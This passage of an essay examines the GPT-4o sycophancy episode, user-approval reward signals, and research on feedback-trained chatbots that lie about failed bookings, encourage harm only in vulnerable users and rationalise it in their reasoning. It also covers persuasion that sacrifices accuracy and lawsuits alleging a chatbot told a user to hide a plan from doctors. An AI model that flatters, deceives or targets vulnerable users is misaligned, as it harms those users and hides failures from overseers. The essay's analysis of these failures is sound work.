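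This is good evidence that people can adapt to open models with the hacking abilities of 2026. It provides little evidence about dangers such as biological weapons, because harm to people can't be repaired by copying a fix, as software can. The record also covers only the time these models have been available, which for GLM-5.3 was a few months. An open model that proved harmless in its first months could still become dangerous when somebody builds better software around it.

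Delay can also do permanent harm. If a model would have helped find a treatment a year sooner, some patients will die in that year. Whether this outweighs the value of waiting depends on how close the decision was. In the example with a 10% chance of harm, waiting was worth 9 and an irreversible release 8, so a permanent loss of more than 1 from the delay would make release the better choice. With a 20% chance of harm, when research can reveal the answer, the loss would have to exceed 12.

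Delaying the release of a model's weights doesn't stop people from using the model. Patients can still benefit from a closed service, so people lose only what they would gain from having the weights as well. That extra benefit may be small for a drug company that can buy access. It is larger for a safety researcher who needs to see inside the model, or for people whom the developer or its government won't serve.

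Delaying release could do the most harm to the balance of power. If a few companies or governments had exclusive use of the best models for long enough, they might gain a lead that later publication wouldn't undo. Six months is probably too short for that, and a permanent ban on open weights would make it much more likely. A short delay helps only if people use it to learn or prepare. For example, the eventual release will be safer if testers spend the six months attacking the model and website owners install fixes.

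## GPT-4o and flattery: when users' approval is what gets optimized

OpenAI never published GPT-4o's weights, so when an update went wrong in April 2025, the company could restore the earlier version within days. The problem was harder to detect, because the update had made GPT-4o flatter its users, and many of them liked the flattery.

### The April update

GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. (Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to flatter people or agree with them too readily.) OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. The account explains that during training OpenAI scores a model's responses with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

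For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added fresher data. In its early assessment, OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Outsiders can't check how much each change mattered because OpenAI holds the training records, much as Ethyl held most of the evidence about lead.

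OpenAI's automated tests of the new version generally looked good, but none of the tests it ran before launches measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and launched it.

OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update on Friday 25 April. The new version complimented users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day.

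The response lag was therefore under a week, compared with 13 years for the ozone treaty. Harm to people who had already acted on bad advice might last longer, but ending the flattery required no new invention, law or negotiation.

### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Paying customers objected so strongly that OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. The version they wanted back had been without the April update for months, but The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes it as people-pleasing too and reports that some users had become attached to it.

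OpenAI (2026) later explained that these customers liked GPT-4o's warmth and wanted more time to move their work to another model. It made the personalities of newer models more adjustable, then retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. By then only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day. That figure may understate demand, since OpenAI had restored the model only for paying subscribers, and 0.1% of 500 million people would still be half a million. Shortly before the retirement, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users were making their own versions. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that the company kept GPT-4o available to software developers.

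The protest to bring back GPT-4o shows that customers can use their leverage over a company to keep a product that flatters them, whereas the factory's neighbours would not have campaigned to bring back the soot. The protest doesn't show that GPT-4o harmed the people who missed it, and adults may have good reasons to prefer a friendly model.

### Approval as both target and test

When a factory emits more soot, its neighbours complain more. The complaints are useful because the owner isn't trying to maximize the neighbours' satisfaction, and the chimney doesn't change what they think of soot.

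A chatbot's ratings can rise while its users lose more money. Suppose 100 people each ask a chatbot about a business plan that is bound to fail. If it answers honestly, 60 of them give it a thumbs-up and ten go ahead with the plan anyway. If it flatters them, 80 give it a thumbs-up and 30 go ahead. Each person who goes ahead loses $5,000. Training on the ratings favours flattery, and as the model learns to flatter, approval rises by a third and total losses triple from $50,000 to $150,000.

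Reasonable users can approve of flattery because they rate the answer immediately, months before the business fails, and never see the honest answer they might have received. Even after the failure, they may blame the market.

A company could still catch the problem by checking the model against something other than approval. But the user trial that reassured OpenAI relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model. OpenAI had also trained the model partly on such ratings, so if they rewarded flattery during training, they would also reward it in the trial.

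Some of the harm also falls on people who don't rate the chatbot's responses. If a chatbot tells a man he was right to shout at his sister, he can give the response a thumbs-up, but his sister can't rate it. Her loss is an ordinary externality, and it would be missing from the ratings even if every user judged their own interests perfectly.

### Training a chatbot on simulated users

Five months before the April update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when developers train a model on user ratings. They reported the results in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, which appeared at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2025. The researchers took a small model that already had safety training, had it talk to users simulated by other AI models, and repeatedly retrained it on the conversations those users rated especially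 well or badly.

In one setting, users asked for help with booking a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad ratings if told about it, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, modelled on therapy, users wanted support for harmful behaviour such as drug abuse, and the chatbot learned to encourage it. The chatbot learned both responses within a few rounds of training.

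The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to identify these users from the information it had about them and to encourage harmful behavior only in them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

Average ratings would hide this almost completely. Suppose that 980 of a chatbot's 1,000 users approve of its answers 70% of the time, however it treats the other 20. Those 20 are vulnerable, and they approve 30% of the time when it advises them well and 90% of the time when it encourages them. When the chatbot starts harming them by switching from good advice to encouragement, overall approval rises from 69.2% to 70.4%, which the developer would probably take as a small improvement.

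Standard public tests of sycophancy and toxicity often didn't reveal the harm either, because the chatbots scored no worse on them than before training. With 2% of users vulnerable, any difference in scores disappeared. Adding ordinary safety data to the training improved the test scores but did little to stop the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying and started talking users out of booking, which was harder to detect.

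When Williams and colleagues let the chatbot write out its reasoning before answering, that reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, but it would have reassured a reviewer who trusted it.

The main weakness of this experiment is that its users were artificial and the researchers designed some of them to reward harm, so it can't show how many real people would. The 2% finding makes this less of a problem, because it requires only a few such people to exist. The April update doesn't confirm that finding, since GPT-4o flattered people so widely that they soon noticed. Flattery aimed at one user in fifty would have been much harder to see in two days of monitoring.

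### How flattery affects people's judgement

Experiments on people suggest that flattery can affect a large share of users. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first found that 11 leading models endorsed users' past or planned actions 49% more often than people did, on average. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases.

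The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it with an AI model in eight rounds of live chat. Half talked to a model that endorsed their actions about as often as commercial models do, and half talked to one that didn't endorse them. Those who talked to the flattering model then rated themselves about one point (25%) more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than the other half did, and were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

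These participants rated the flattering model's answers 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Participants often described flattering models as "objective" or "fair". A company that compared the two versions by user ratings would therefore have chosen the one that made people less willing to apologize.

The study doesn't establish how much harm flattery does in ordinary life. It compared a model that approved of people's actions with one that disapproved, and had no neutral version because participants tended to take neutral answers as approval. Part of the gap may therefore exist because the disapproving model made people more apologetic. The researchers also couldn't know who had really been at fault in participants' own conflicts, and they measured intentions after a single conversation. The other two experiments partly avoid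 the uncertainty about fault, since participants imagined themselves in disputes where the forum had already judged them to be in the wrong. The effects were larger in those experiments.

In one experiment, the researchers varied the tone of the answers separately from their content. Endorsement significantly affected how right people felt and how willing they were to apologize, but a warm, human-like tone did not. OpenAI might therefore be able to give customers who miss GPT-4o much of the warmth they asked for without telling them they are always right. However, labelling the answers as coming from an AI system didn't protect people, so a warning label on its own would probably do little.

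### Persuasion at the expense of accuracy

Flattery confirms what people already think, but developers can also train a chatbot to change their views. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of this so far, found a similar conflict between what was measured and what was left out. It covered 19 AI models and 707 political issues in three experiments with 76,977 British adults. The researchers instructed the chatbots to persuade people of a given position. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

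The most persuasive model reported was a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, which moved opinions by almost 12 points compared with a control group. When the researchers contacted participants from one experiment a month later, 36% to 42% of the change remained.

Bigger models were more persuasive, but training and instructions mattered more. The researchers trained a second model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small open model that could run on a laptop from about six points to nine, roughly the same as a 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. The most effective instruction told the chatbot to give people lots of facts and evidence, which made it 27% more persuasive than telling it to be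 as persuasive as it could. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point.

The researchers also checked 466,769 of the chatbots' factual claims and found that the methods that made chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate. The measurable objective, persuasion, left out accuracy. People were most easily persuaded by what looked like evidence, and more of that evidence was wrong when these methods were used.

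The researchers instructed the chatbots to persuade, so these results don't show that a chatbot will change anyone's politics without being told to. They also paid the participants and measured most of the effect immediately afterwards. An opponent's chatbot could also argue the other side. But people complain only about what they believe is wrong, so a system that can change their beliefs by ten points in nine minutes could also change how much they complain.

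### Christiano's argument about easily measured goals

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano predicted that this problem would eventually affect whole societies. He began by distinguishing goals that are easy to measure from goals that aren't. Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many approaches and keep the ones that work. Trial and error doesn't work the same way for helping Bob figure out whether he should vote for Alice, because no quick measurement shows whether he reached the right answer.

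Measurable goals have always been easier to pursue than unmeasurable ones, and machine learning widens the gap because it can try vastly more approaches. Christiano expected people to choose proxies for the goals they couldn't easily measure. These proxies would work well at first and then fail, as the recommender's did in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. Police forces, for example, might aim for fewer complaints and a public that feels safer. At first the best way to do this is to prevent crime, but under enough optimization it becomes easier to hide failures, suppress complaints and manipulate citizens into feeling safe. Companies would go from serving customers to manipulating them, and legislators would be rewarded for managing the public's perception of problems.

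Christiano expected that people would, for a while, notice such problems, improve the proxies and forbid the worst abuses. But as the world grew more complicated, that work would become too hard for unaided human judgement, and people would hand it over to systems that also pursued something measurable. There might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

The beginning of the GPT-4o episode fits this argument closely. Approval went up, the model got worse, and the measurements OpenAI had before launch mostly looked good. The repairs fit the argument too. In its first statement, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which is a better proxy than an immediate thumbs-up but is still a measure of satisfaction. The company also started testing for sycophancy before launches and decided that poor behaviour could block a release even when users'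 ratings were good. Christiano expected such repairs to work at first, so both he and a more optimistic observer would have predicted their success so far.

The rest of the prediction hasn't come true in this case. GPT-4o flattered people, but it didn't stop them from complaining in public or stop OpenAI from listening. A user on OpenAI's forum called the model's praise "manipulation" in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*. Ratings had become misleading, but other feedback still worked well enough for the company to reverse course within days.

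Some lawsuits describe something closer to suppression. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* (2026) reports that the parents of a woman who died allege GPT-4o made her a 25-day plan for coming off her seizure medicine and told her to hide it from her doctors. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from confiding in their parents, the authorities or friends. If these claims are true, the chatbot helped hide the harm from the people best placed to notice it. No court has established that they are, and even if one did, the cause might be something other than training on users' approval.

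### Why the complaints got through

OpenAI's critics were lucky that the change was sudden. People who had used ChatGPT the week before could tell it was behaving differently, and some of the praise was absurd. If the same change had arrived over two years, each month's version would have seemed much like the last. Cheng and colleagues measured a less conspicuous kind of endorsement across 11 models, and users didn't force anyone to withdraw it within a week.

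The complaints also spread through channels that OpenAI didn't control and hadn't trained the model to influence. Fast Feed's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* notes that the critics included Emmett Shear, who had briefly run OpenAI, and the chief executive of Hugging Face, a company that distributes open AI models. By 30 April, several journalists who wanted to cover the episode had contacted Willison (2025), who wrote about it in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. Bad publicity could drive customers away from OpenAI, as long as they had an alternative.

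Rival companies are a less reliable safeguard. They help when one company's product gets worse in a way users dislike, because users can compare and leave, but they may make the problem worse when users like the fault. If a flattering model makes people 13% more likely to return, a company that stops flattering them gives its rivals an advantage. The 11 models in the study came from competing companies or from developers of open models, and they still sided with users far more often than people did.

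Researchers can study flattery without relying on users to notice it. Cheng and colleagues compared the models' answers with human judgements instead of the users' own ratings. But such tests cover only the behaviour researchers think to look for. Williams and colleagues found that detecting the harm to the vulnerable 2% in their simulation required checking conversations like those used in training. Only the developer has those conversations, so outside researchers could easily miss the harm.

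The law has reacted much more slowly, but it can represent people other than the users. In June 2025 the New York Times reported on people whom chatbots had drawn into delusions. The report prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on sycophancy, and in December state attorneys general (2025) sent 13 AI companies a letter that defined sycophancy in almost the same words as the brief. OpenAI had published its own account of the April update, which helped outsiders hold the company to it. The attorneys general cited that account as evidence that too much weight on thumbs-up ratings can make a model sycophantic.

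| Response | Date | Time since the update reached everyone |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI changes the model's instructions | 27 April 2025 | 2 days |
| OpenAI begins restoring the old version | 28 April 2025 | 3 days |
| Attorneys general write to AI companies | 9 December 2025 | 7 months |
| OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT | 13 February 2026 | 9 months |
| Florida sues OpenAI | June 2026 | about 14 months |
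| Eight more states sue | 14 October 2026 | almost 18 months |

Florida's case was the first by a state, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. The eight October suits came from Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The main charge in these suits is that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they weren't, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The states also present sycophancy and the models' imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to keep them engaged and dependent. OpenAI describes the April flattery as an unintended mistake.

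These arguments don't require users to have disliked ChatGPT. A state can sue over a product its customers love, and a parent can sue over a conversation a child rated highly. Courts can also order a company to hand over internal records, which journalists and researchers can't do.

None of the state suits appears to have reached a verdict by early December 2026. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. The company introduced a version for teenagers in August, so the allegations may all concern earlier products. However, the watchdog group Common Sense Media found that some of the new protections don't work as intended. In the same month, Meta settled similar claims about social media for $18 billion and agreed to stronger safety measures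 for children. Such lawsuits can change what a large company does, but a model may have been replaced several times before they succeed.

In their letter, the attorneys general had asked for faster remedies. They wanted companies to check that their complaint channels work, publish statistics on complaints about sycophancy, and notify users who had been exposed to harmful flattery. They also wanted companies to let independent researchers test models before release and publish the results without the company's approval. Independent testing is probably the most valuable of these, since complaint statistics leave out anyone who doesn't know they have been flattered. OpenAI took about two days to act on the flattery in April 2025, and less than one day in August to act on complaints that it had taken GPT-4o away.
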